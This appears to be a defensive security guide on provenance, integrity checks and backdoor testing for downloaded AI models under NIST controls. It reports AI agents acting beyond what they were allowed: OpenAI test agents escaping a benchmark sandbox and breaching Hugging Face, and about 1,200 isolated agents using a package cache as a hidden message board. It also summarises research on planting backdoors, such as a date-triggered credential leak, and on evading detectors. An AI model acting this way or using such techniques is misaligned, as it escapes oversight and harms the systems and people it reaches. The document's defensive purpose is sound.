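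The attack is somewhat artificial because the secret key must be on the victim's system, for example in an environment variable. An attacker who can set that variable may have easier ways to cause harm. The `Mir2k` attackers needed no such key when they changed their chat templates. The study is more useful as evidence that signing only the weights leaves other files open to change.

Arif and colleagues say that signing every file would block the attack. This follows from how signatures work, but they did not measure it. It also depends on checking that the signature comes from the expected signer, because the attacker in this study repackages a model and uploads it again, and could sign the whole package under another name.

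The team's remedy, TIF-BAH, compares the wrapper with a trusted copy while the system runs, blocks the wrapper if the two differ, and keeps a record for later audits. This requires a clean copy, which many open-source projects don't provide.

The OpenSSF tool signs the whole folder unless the publisher excludes files, so an organization should confirm that the manifest lists the chat template, configuration and tokenizer files. The publisher's signature can't cover a wrapper that the organization writes itself, so the organization should sign the wrapper and the model together.

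### The signed original and the compressed copy

The second study is about models compressed after the developer signed them. Most people who run models locally use a compressed GGUF file, often from a third party, and the developer's signature doesn't cover that file.

Whoever compresses a signed model could also sign the compressed file, but this would only show who made it. A dishonest converter could alter the weights and sign the result. To confirm that the file came from the signed original, someone has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same bytes.

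Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often the available records would allow this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. They looked for four things in each of the remaining 198:

- the uncompressed weights
- the version of the compression software
- the calibration file, which records how much each weight matters, if the converter used one
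- the build environment, such as the processor type and compiler settings

None of the 198 recorded all four. The weights and any calibration file were available for 148, or for 111 under a stricter rule. Nineteen model cards named the software version, but none gave enough detail about the environment. No file had a complete record partly because the GGUF format has no field for this information. It may still be possible to rebuild the files.

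Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight compressed files from four repositories of Qwen models:

| What they used | Files rebuilt exactly, of 8 |
|---|---|
| The published files and the model card's information | 1 |
| The same, plus two missing details, on an x86 processor | 7 |
| The same, plus two missing details, on an Arm processor | 5 |

One missing detail was the recipe, the level of compression used for each part of a model. The publisher had stored some parts more precisely than others, although the label "Q4_K_M" suggests a single level. A verifier can read the recipe from the compressed file. For one model, the team rebuilt none of 23 versions from their labels alone, and all 23 once it had the recipes.

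The other detail was how the software rounds numbers. When it computes *a × b + c*, some builds round once at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. The results can differ very slightly, which sometimes changes the scale the software chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers. In a separate test, turning off the combined multiply-and-add, which rounds only once, made the results identical on both processor types for all four kinds of compression. The change had no measurable effect on quality in the one model the team checked.

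When the team recomputed the calibration file from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly, and using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A verifier therefore needs the original calibration file and its hash. The eighth model file came from an older version of the software, and the team never found settings that reproduced it.

Accepting a close match would be risky because untampered rebuilds differed enough for an attacker to hide small changes to almost 0.2% of the weights, or about 2 million weights in the model tested. A few well-chosen changes made one model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and these changes passed all three of the team's statistical tests.

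Rebuilding a random sample of the file is also a poor shortcut. If an attacker changed 10 blocks out of a million, a verifier would have to rebuild about 26% of the file for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, since the chance of missing all 10 would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. If the attacker changed only one block, the verifier would have to rebuild 95% of the file for the same chance of finding it.

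Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a manifest containing the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the exact calibration file, the build environment, and the tokenizer and template. Independent groups would repeat the compression and publish their results in a public log. They also want llama.cpp, the most common compression software for GGUF, to make consistent rounding the default. That change was still awaiting approval in September 2026.

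An Internet-Draft by Sharif, a proposal the IETF standards body hasn't adopted, also covers compressed models. It would record hashes of the original model, the compressed file and the software. Liu and Tsai point out that it doesn't require the calibration file or enough detail to recreate the environment.

Neither proposal would detect an original that its developer designed to misbehave only after compression. Repeating the compression honestly would reproduce the harmful model.

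An organization can avoid most of this by doing its own compression from the signed original, recording the settings and signing the result. If that isn't practical, it should list the converter as a separate party in the SR-4 record and note that nobody has confirmed that the compressed file came from the original.

### Which records meet SR-4

For SR-4, NIST describes provenance as the history of a component's origin, development, ownership, location and changes. No common record for models covers all of this:

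| Record | What it contributes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who vouched for the files, and their exact contents | How somebody made the model, and who had it before |
| AI bill of materials | The model's components, licence and parent model | Proof that the entries are true |
| Build attestation | The process and inputs that produced the files | A way to confirm the training by repeating it |
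| Model card | The purpose, training data and test results, usually in prose | A consistent format, and any link to particular files |

CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats for a bill of materials. SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, is a common basis for build attestations. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by ralphbean, explains that a publisher can put a signature, a build attestation and a bill of materials in the same kind of signed file. A user could then check all of them with similar tools.

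Build attestations are more useful for ordinary software than for models. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto can't properly represent a model's ancestry, because a model may have several parents from different organizations. A merged model, for example, combines the weights of two or more other models.

Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, compared the two bill of materials formats with AIRS, their own framework for documenting the security of language models. Their detailed comparison covers 26 AIRS fields:

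| Type of information | Fields | In SPDX 3.0 | In CycloneDX 1.6 | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and release integrity | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Packaging and safe loading | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Structure, such as the parent model and compression | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Results of security tests | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Performance tests and training cutoff | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 9 | 7 | 14 |

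Nathanson and colleagues prefer SPDX and describe its overlap with CycloneDX as minimal, but their own comparison is less clear. SPDX does better on the parent model and performance tests, which help describe a model's history, while CycloneDX does better on file hashes and inventories, which an organization needs for SI-7 and SR-4(3). Some of these gaps are disputable. For example, SPDX can attach a hash to a file, and CycloneDX has a section for a model's performance metrics.

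By this comparison, neither format has a place for a signature bundle, the compression method or a list of adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour). An organization that uses either format should add these items itself, because an adapter can matter as much as the parent model.

### Stated claims and checkable claims

A complete bill-of-materials form can still contain false information. The AIRS team at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory started with a long form and found that many entries relied on publisher statements that nobody could verify. The team tried the form on Meta's Llama 3.3 models and concluded that each answer should include its source and a confidence level, and that "Undisclosed by publisher" should be an acceptable answer.

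The team then moved towards evidence that software could produce automatically. In a demonstration on a compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the team's checks blocked an unsafe pickle file and rejected a weights file in which the team had changed one byte. The demonstration included only two planned tests on one model, but anyone with the files could repeat them.

An organization can divide its SR-4 record in the same way:

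| Entry | Can others check it? |
|---|---|
| File names and hashes | Yes, from the files |
| Signer | Yes, if they know the expected identity |
| Compression format and tensor shapes | Yes, from the files |
| Test results | Partly, by repeating the tests with the same settings |
| Compression from a named original | Only with the original, the recipe and the other inputs |
| Parent model of a fine-tuned model | Partly, since a matching architecture is weak evidence |
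| Licence | The text, but not always the publisher's right to grant it |
| Training data and cutoff date | Usually not |

Signing a bill of materials doesn't change which group an entry belongs to. If a publisher signs a statement that its training data contained no personal information, the signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the statement is true.

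SR-4 requires valid provenance, so copying a model card into the security plan is a weak way to meet it. A better record gives the source and date of each entry and shows whether anyone checked it. For a compressed model, one entry could read "Parent model: stated by the converter, not confirmed" and another "File hashes: computed on arrival and matched to the signed manifest". The organization should update the record whenever it converts the model, adds an adapter or accepts a new revision, because each changes the model's provenance.

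## Testing for harmful behaviour trained into the weights

A backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a phrase or a date. It exists as a pattern across the weights, not as code. Backdoors enter a model during training, and outsiders usually can't check a publisher's account of its training data.

A model with a backdoor can pass a malware scan. It can also pass the hash and signature checks if the developer signed the weights without knowing they contained the backdoor. Ordinary quality tests probably won't reveal the backdoor unless a test question happens to contain the trigger.

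*SilentCall* (2026) demonstrates the problem in an AI agent, a model that can use software tools. If the agent's instructions give a date in 2026, it completes the user's task and also makes an extra tool call that leaks credentials. With any other year, it only completes the task. An organization that tested this agent in December 2025, using that day's date, would have found nothing wrong, and the leaks would have started in January.

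### Whether SI-3 covers a backdoor in the weights

SI-3 applies even to low-impact systems, so this question matters for any system that uses a downloaded model. SP 800-53 defines malicious code as software or firmware "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that will harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its examples are a virus, a worm, a Trojan horse or another "code-based entity that infects a host".

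There is a good case that the definition covers backdoored weights. NIST's definition of software includes data associated with a program, and weights are data that the loading program depends on. The software definition is limited to programs and data that "may be dynamically written or modified during execution", but this mainly distinguishes software from firmware, and a program can change weights in memory. An attacker who trains an agent to leak credentials intends it to perform an unauthorized process. NIST's discussion of SI-3 also mentions backdoors and logic bombs. A logic bomb is a program that waits for a condition before doing harm, and a trained trigger works in much the same way.

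The main argument against applying SI-3 to trained behaviour is that the control covers malicious "code", and weights contain no instructions. When NIST mentioned backdoors, it probably meant hidden ways into ordinary programs. SI-3 also requires tools that detect and eradicate malicious code, and no available tool reliably does that for trained behaviour.

The definitions in NIST's online glossary don't settle whether weights trained to behave harmfully count as malware. Several describe malware as "a program", which would exclude weights. The related term "malicious logic" covers hardware, firmware or software that somebody intentionally inserts for a harmful purpose. This term is broader because its definition doesn't mention code, but it covers weights only if they count as software.

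Whether or not an organization believes SI-3 covers weights, it needs much the same controls. In its discussion of SI-3, NIST expects organizations to rely on other controls, such as configuration management, trusted procurement and monitoring, where detection methods can't find malicious code.

Once somebody finds a backdoor, it makes sense to treat it as malicious code so that the quarantine and alerts under SI-3 apply. The security plan should also state that the SI-3 scanner can't find backdoors in weights. Otherwise, an official might see SI-3 in the plan and assume the control covers backdoors.

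### How easily an attacker can plant a backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data to try to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

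The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but it didn't work with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and this gave them no extra protection. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned share was tiny:

- Poisoned text: 250 documents × 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words) = 420,000 tokens
- Share of all training text: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

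Gibberish is a fairly mild harm, and many open models are now much larger than 13 billion parameters. But other experiments produced more serious behaviour and used larger models:

- Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.
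- *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for testing backdoor detectors, contains roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their triggers do such things as suppress refusals or slant the model's opinions, with high success rates.
- *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) found that poisoning 1% of the training data could be enough to plant a backdoor in a model that generates images.

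The figure of 250 documents matters most for models from honest developers, who may unknowingly collect poisoned pages from the public web. A dishonest fine-tuner controls all of its training data and can include any number of poisoned examples.

### How well backdoors survive further training

Souly and colleagues tested whether further training on clean data would remove a backdoor from a 6.9-billion-parameter model that switched from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor worked almost every time at first and weakened slowly over at least 1,700 steps of this training. The rate depended on how the team had mixed the poisoned examples into the original data. The team compared only three mixtures, so it drew no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

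Most organizations that fine-tune a downloaded model probably use much less data than this. Safety training isn't a dependable remedy either. *SilentCall* describes the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiments, in which models produced harmful text when given cues such as the stated year, and still did so after safety training.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a more specialized form of training, targeted latent adversarial training, improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. The method disturbs the model's internal values to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to resist that behaviour. An organization could use it to reduce the risk, but would then have to test the new model and still couldn't confirm that the backdoor was gone.

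### What detectors can find

Several recent methods look for backdoors without a model's training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarizes results for a Microsoft scanner and for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal values. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) introduces a test that examines the weights without running the model. *TokenScanner* (2026) covers adapters for image generators.

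| Method | Access needed | What it assumes | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights, and the ability to run the model | A fixed trigger that the model has memorized | Detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones | Language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters |
| Test of the weights alone | The weights | A trigger phrase, and an attacker who hasn't trained the model to pass the test | Identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 backdoors | Two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium |
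| TokenScanner | The adapter, but no prompts containing the trigger | A trigger in the model's vocabulary | Detected 96.55% of backdoors, with a false alarm rate of 10.95% | Image-generator adapters, with seven kinds of attack |
| Probes | The model's internal values as it runs | Harmful behaviour that is about to start | AUROC above 99% | Language models with deliberately planted backdoors |

AUROC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. The probes detect when the model is about to misbehave rather than looking for a trigger, so they are more useful during operation than for approving a model.

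Microsoft's scanner samples text from the model, which may repeat some of the poisoned examples it memorized. The scanner then looks for recurring phrases and checks whether each one changes the model's output and internal attention in a suspicious way. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8¹³).

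The scanner also depends on the model outputting what it memorized. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor concerned an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor.

Another scanner, BAIT, starts from the harmful output instead. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT relies on a backdoored model completing the attacker's chosen text when given a normal prompt and the first token of that text. This suits backdoors that always produce the same words, so it is a poor fit for one that produces different insecure code each time.

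Some poisoned models have no trigger and misbehave whenever they perform a certain kind of task, so a search for a trigger can't succeed. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a publicly released trigger scanner on 18 such models, and the scanner flagged none of them. On a model that had a trigger, the same scanner ranked the true trigger first. A lower alarm threshold would not have helped, because the median score was 0.14 for the poisoned models and 0.17 for the clean ones. However, the text that the scanner extracted from all 18 models contained fragments of the biased content, so a person who read it might have noticed a problem.

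An attacker who knows how a detector works can also train a model to evade it. The weights-only test missed both backdoors designed this way, even though they still worked every time and the model's ordinary accuracy didn't change. Its result of 14 out of 14 therefore applies, for now, only to attackers who did not try to evade it. A better version of the test may be possible, because the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights in all eight altered models.

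These results make an alarm much more informative than a clean scan. An alarm is a good reason to hold a model until somebody investigates. A clean scan makes a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger less likely, but it's weak evidence about other kinds of backdoor or about models much larger than those tested. Before relying on a detector, an organization should try it on backdoored models similar in size to the ones it plans to scan, and ToxScreen could be useful for this.

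### The controls that require testing

The catalogue has no control written for backdoors in weights, but it does have several that can require somebody to test a model's behaviour:

| Control | What it requires | For a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| SR-5(2) | Assessment before selection, acceptance, modification or update | Testing before first use, before each new revision, and after any fine-tuning or compression |
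| SR-6(1) | Analysis or testing of listed supply chain elements, processes and actors, by the organization or a third party | Examining the fine-tuner or converter, and the tools they use |
| SA-11 | A developer who plans tests, carries them out, produces evidence and corrects flaws | Testing by the organization's own team if it fine-tunes the model |
| CA-8 | Penetration testing of listed systems or components at a chosen frequency | Attempts to make the model misbehave in the system that uses it |

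SR-5(2) is the best control for this testing, although no FedRAMP class includes it. In its discussion of the control, NIST lists backdoors as one thing an assessment should look for and black-box testing, which examines only inputs and outputs, as one method.

SR-6(1), "testing and analysis", applies to supply chain elements, which NIST defines as organizations, entities or tools used to develop and deliver a system, so it doesn't clearly cover a test of the delivered model. The control is more useful for checking a converter's process. For example, the organization could run the converter's software on a known clean model and compare the converted model's behaviour with the original's.

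SA-11 places its requirements on the developer. For a free model, the organization can usually only read whatever test results the publisher offers and treat them as claims. If the organization fine-tunes the model, its team becomes a developer and should repeat the same tests after each round of training, which SA-11 calls regression testing. NIST's draft outline adds, under the quality metrics control SA-15(1), that organizations aren't expected to deploy models that miss the metrics they have set. The team should therefore decide what counts as a failure before it sees the results.

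CA-8 applies only to the systems or components that the organization lists. SAFE-AI assigns penetration testing to the environment and the AI platform as a protection against backdoors, but not to models. An organization that copied this mapping could test the server thoroughly without ever trying to trigger harmful behaviour in the model. The CA-8 list should include the model and every tool it can use.

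### A procedure for testing a model

1. **Describe the expected behaviour.** List the tasks the model will perform, the tools it needs, and actions that would count as a failure, such as sending data to an unknown address.
2. **Set up a separate test environment.** Use the real system's instructions and templates, but replace its tools and credentials with harmless copies that record every attempt to use them. CM-4(1) covers analysing changes in such an environment, and its wording includes looking for "intentional malice".
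3. **Compare the model with its parent.** Give both the same prompts with the same settings, and investigate differences that the fine-tuning or conversion doesn't explain.
4. **Test the intended use.** Run typical tasks and vary ordinary details such as the date, language, user's role and names of organizations.
5. **Run a detector.** Choose one whose tests included similar models, and read the text it extracts as well as the score.
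6. **Try to provoke misuse.** Tell the penetration testers how the system works and which tools the model has, so that they spend their time on plausible attacks.

In step 3, the parent has to run with the same template and surrounding code, because these can contain a hidden condition of their own, as in the "Conjunctive Poisoning" study. The expected differences depend on how the model was modified. A compressed copy should usually give answers close to the original's, so a large change on one subject is suspicious. A model fine-tuned for legal work will answer legal questions differently, but there is no obvious reason for a change in how favourably it describes a particular company.

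Comparing models' internal values can reveal more than comparing their answers. In the Harry Potter experiment, only one of 512 texts was relevant. It was easy to overlook, but it stood out when the researchers scored the texts by comparing the suspect model with another model. The researchers learned from it which subject to investigate, but the text didn't activate the backdoor.

Comparing a model with its parent will not reveal a backdoor they share, because both will behave alike. The organization could also compare the model with an unrelated one, though it would have to sort through many more innocent differences. A model trained from scratch has no parent, so the organization could compare it only with an unrelated model or an earlier approved revision.

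Step 4 works best when the tests differ in one detail at a time. Running 200 typical requests with each of five dates takes 1,000 runs. If one of those dates were in 2026, the test would probably expose an agent like the one in *SilentCall*, because the agent would make the extra tool call only with that date.

Random prompts are much less efficient. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including it:

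- Chance of missing it 1,000 times: 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = about 90%
- Prompts needed for a 95% chance of including it: about 30,000

Neither method is likely to find a secret phrase that no normal user would type. Guessing a similar phrase may not help, because Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling the trigger did not activate their language-switching backdoors. Testing is therefore better at finding backdoors that ordinary use would activate than those that need a specific message from the attacker.

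### Limiting what the model can reach

Since tests can miss a backdoor, the organization should also limit the harm a backdoor could do. AC-6 (least privilege) and CM-7 (least functionality) support this. An agent that sorts incoming mail may need to read messages and apply labels, but it probably doesn't need to send mail, read passwords or open web pages. If the organization blocks those actions, the agent can't take them even when a trigger activates a backdoor.

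The system can also check each tool call before carrying it out. *SilentCall* tests defences of this kind, which examine the agent's attempted actions instead of searching for the trigger. They can work without access to the training data or weights. For the mail agent, a simple rule could reject every call except the two the agent needs.

Filtering the model's input is a weaker substitute. *Token by Token, Compromised* tested several prompt scanners on image-generating models with backdoors, using 100 prompts for each kind of trigger. One scanner flagged 70% of the prompts in which lookalike characters replaced normal letters. Triggers made of inserted words almost always got past every scanner, because normal words contain nothing unusual for a filter to detect.

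Limiting a model's tools doesn't protect against harmful text. A model that summarizes contracts could leave out a clause when its input contains a trigger, and a coding model could insert a security flaw. The organization needs separate checks for those outputs, such as having a person read the original contract or putting new code through the usual security review. If a check isn't practical and a wrong answer could do serious harm, the organization has good reason to choose a model from a developer it trusts more, or not to use a model for that task.

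### Recording the remaining risk

In SAFE-AI, Kressel and colleagues write that poisoning attacks "may be undetected even with vigilant monitoring and testing", because there are so many ways to carry them out and nobody knows all of them. They define residual risk as the risk that remains after an organization applies its security measures, and say the organization can accept, transfer or ignore it, or manage it by other means. Ignoring it isn't really an option for a federal system, because the official who authorizes the system must explicitly accept its risk.

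The risk record should give that official enough information to make the decision. "The model has no backdoor" would be false assurance, and "AI models may contain backdoors" would be too vague to act on. An entry for the mail agent could read:

> The team compared this revision with its parent on 2,000 prompts, ran 200 typical tasks with five different dates, and found no unexplained behaviour. The detector found no trigger, but its published tests didn't include models of this size. A secret trigger could still exist and cause the agent to mislabel messages or hide them from staff, but the agent has no tool for sending data out or deleting mail. Staff check a sample of the labels each week.

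The entry should also name the person who accepted the risk and the changes that would require a new decision. These include a new revision and, even if the weights stay the same, a new tool. For example, a backdoor that can only mislabel messages could leak them if the model gained permission to send mail.

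## Monitoring approved models and responding to a compromise

An approved model can turn out to be unsafe even if its files never change, because the first review may have missed a problem. Somebody may also alter the files or break into the hub that supplied them. The organization therefore has to know which models it runs and where the copies are, and be able to stop using any model quickly.

### The internal registry

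An internal registry is an organization's own store of approved models, from which its systems must load them. It can be as simple as a file server with one folder for each approved revision.

CM-8 requires an inventory of system components that is detailed enough for tracking them. An entry for a model could contain:

- the repository name, the full commit identifier and the hash of the manifest
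- the publisher and the parent model
- every converted, compressed or fine-tuned copy, with a link to the model it came from
- the systems that load the model, and the person responsible for each
- its status, such as approved, on hold or withdrawn

CM-5 restricts who can change a system. Serving systems need only read access to the registry, while the approval team needs write access. An engineer who fine-tunes an approved model should submit the result to a separate quarantine area. The same restrictions should cover the manifests and the status field, since anyone who can change "withdrawn" back to "approved" can undo an emergency response.

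The registry is of little use if people can bypass it. A firewall rule can block access to the model hubs from every machine except the intake machine, which downloads and scans new models. Hugging Face's download library also has an offline setting, `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1`, which prevents accidental downloads, but a user who controls the program can turn it off.

Models can also arrive inside other software. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, found five code repositories that published container images containing the same flagged model. A firewall rule for model hubs wouldn't stop these images, so the organization should search container images for models too.

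A registry can itself be a weak point. OpenAI ran an internal package repository, JFrog's Artifactory, for AI agents it was testing in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the repository's cache as a message board. They needed only permission to install packages. METR understood that Artifactory wasn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate.

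A model registry could have a similar problem if it automatically fetched and stored whatever a user requested, because people with "read" access could then add unreviewed models. Keeping approved models in separate storage that fetches nothing automatically is safer. The registry software should also be patched quickly and require a login. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that JFrog patched several Artifactory flaws that attackers could combine into a critical attack if anonymous access was on. Anonymous access is off by default in Artifactory.

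### Registry or direct loading

The alternative is for each server to load its model from the hub when it starts. This table compares the two for 50 servers that each need the same 140 GB model:

| | Loading from the hub | Loading from a registry |
|---|---|---|
| Download from outside when all 50 servers are new | 7,000 GB | 140 GB |
| Extra storage for 20 approved models of this size | None | 2,800 GB, plus backups |
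| Staff work | Little | Running the registry and reviewing each revision |
| The hub is unavailable or removes the model | New servers can't start | Servers start normally |
| An attacker takes over the publisher's account | Servers without a pinned revision may load the attacker's files | Nothing changes until somebody approves a new revision |
| Hub access tokens | Possibly one on every server | One on the intake machine |
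| The registry fails or an attacker alters it | No effect | It may affect every system |

The registry's main cost is staff time rather than storage. A small team that uses one public model could get much of the protection by pinning the revision and checking the file hash when the model loads. A registry becomes worthwhile when several systems share models, or when the organization can't tolerate an outage at the hub.

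### Integrity alerts and automatic shutdown

SI-7(2) requires automated tools that notify chosen people when an integrity check finds a discrepancy. FedRAMP includes it only in class D, but a class C provider can list an alert among its actions under SI-7. A useful alert would list the model, file and server, the expected and actual hashes, and the time of the last successful check.

SI-7(7) requires the organization to include these detections in its incident response. The team has to investigate the period starting at the last successful check. If a stored file passed on 3 June and failed on 1 July, somebody could have altered it at any time in those four weeks. The team then has to find out whether any server loaded the altered file. If none did, the answers users received came from the approved copy. The organization needs a log of every model load, with the hash of the manifest, to determine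 this.

SI-7(5) requires the system to respond automatically to an integrity violation. The organization chooses whether the system shuts down, restarts or applies other controls. Shutdown is a sensible choice for an agent that can transfer money, since a few hours' delay is probably less harmful than a fraudulent payment.

For other systems, shutdown can do more harm than the mismatch. Suppose 50 servers run a model that helps staff spot urgent calls to an emergency line, and a failing disk damages one server's configuration file. Shutting down the whole system would deprive staff of the model's help on every call, while taking the damaged server out of service would reduce capacity by 2%.

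If each of the 50 servers checks its files daily, the organization runs 18,250 checks a year. If one check in 10,000 fails for this kind of harmless reason, the organization would have about two false alarms a year, and each would cause a complete outage.

If servers shut down whenever a model file fails its check, an error in the manifest would stop every server at its next check, and an attacker could stop the service by altering a single byte. Restarting a server would discard the copy in memory, which may have come from verified files, and leave the server with only the damaged file to load.

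For most systems, the best automatic response is therefore to block the altered file, take the affected server out of service and fetch a verified copy from the registry. SI-4(7), which covers responses to suspicious events, also calls for the "least-disruptive actions", although no FedRAMP class includes it. A person can decide whether to stop the whole system, but if an altered model has already run with access to dangerous tools, the system should cut off those tools immediately.

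### Advisories, and what can replace a notification agreement

SI-5 requires an organization to receive security alerts from outside bodies it chooses and pass them on to the people who need them. The organization must also carry out security directives on time or tell the issuer how far it has fallen short. All three FedRAMP classes include SI-5. For models, the sources of alerts should include the hub, each model's developer, and databases of flaws in the software that loads models.

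Notices from national agencies are useful but may come later than the hub's own. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026, and ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) followed on 21 July. An organization that relied only on ThaiCERT's notice would have learned of the break-in five days after the hub disclosed it.

Alerts about models are also harder to act on than alerts about ordinary software. Tools such as `npm audit` compare a program's packages with a list of known flaws and warn the developer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no equivalent tool warns a developer when a program loads a flagged model. The organization therefore has to check each advisory against its own inventory by name, hash and parent model.

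The text of SR-8, which FedRAMP reproduces, requires procedures as well as agreements for notification of supply chain compromises. The publisher of a free model usually owes its users nothing, but the organization can build a partial substitute:

- It can make agreements with the companies it does pay, such as a cloud catalogue or a contractor that fine-tunes the model.
- It can download models through a hub account with an email address that somebody reads. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) promised to contact affected parties directly, which would be difficult for somebody who had downloaded files anonymously.
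- It can check every approved repository daily for a new owner, new commits, a changed scan label or removal.
- It can make one person responsible for following each developer's announcements.

These measures cover the procedures in SR-8 but not the agreement with the publisher. The organization should record the missing agreement as a gap, because a daily check does not fully replace it.

Even a contract has limits, because a supplier can report only what it knows. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

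### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems through Hugging Face's dataset-processing software.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face believed their goal was to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR later studied the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI and concluded that their main goal was to learn how the scoring worked.

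| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | First agent action that Hugging Face could recover, outside its own systems |
| 11 July | The agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline |
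| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation |

An organization that loaded models directly from the hub could therefore have kept loading them for five days, from 11 to 16 July, without knowing about the break-in.

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. It was still assessing the effect on customers.

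Hugging Face's later account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), was more definite. According to its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents accessed five customer datasets, which seemed to be connected to the benchmark. They also read records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no effect on any other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

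Beyond the five datasets, the agents also obtained write access to some of the company's internal source code repositories. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face blocked 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one object containing 136 keys. The company found no unauthorized code changes and no unauthorized packages that shipped.

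The evidence that the hosted models are intact comes mainly from Hugging Face's own investigation, carried out with support from outside forensic specialists. METR's report doesn't confirm that they are intact, because METR examined the agents' behaviour and not the files on the hub. There is no good reason to think that the agents altered a model, and neither explanation of their motive would have required them to, but an attacker with similar access and a different aim might have tried.

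Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. The review matters most to organizations that publish models, because someone with a stolen token that allows uploads could alter those models.

Since Hugging Face found no altered models, the incident didn't test users' integrity checks. It does show which ones an organization could still have relied on while the hub itself was in doubt:

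| Check | Still reliable? |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the organization's own manifest from before 11 July | Yes, because the reference hashes were stored elsewhere |
| The developer's signature, with the expected signer taken from the developer's website | Yes, unless the attacker also had the developer's key or account |
| Comparison with the hash on the hub | No, because an attacker who controlled the hub could change both |
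| The hub's scan label | No, for the same reason |
| A pinned revision with no other check | Only partly, because the hub still chooses which files to send |

A model that an organization first downloaded between 11 and 13 July is harder to check, because the organization has no earlier manifest to compare it with. A cautious organization could have put such models on hold until it compared them with a signed manifest or another organization's older copy. Systems that loaded models from an internal registry could have kept running in the meantime.

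### How flagged models spread

An organization that learns a model is unsafe may also be using a model or application that someone else built from it. Nguyen and colleagues measured how common this is, starting with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged in its public database by January 2026. They searched GitHub for the models' names and used Hugging Face's records to trace derived models and Spaces.

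| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Models fine-tuned from them | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models, with 22,963 downloads |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

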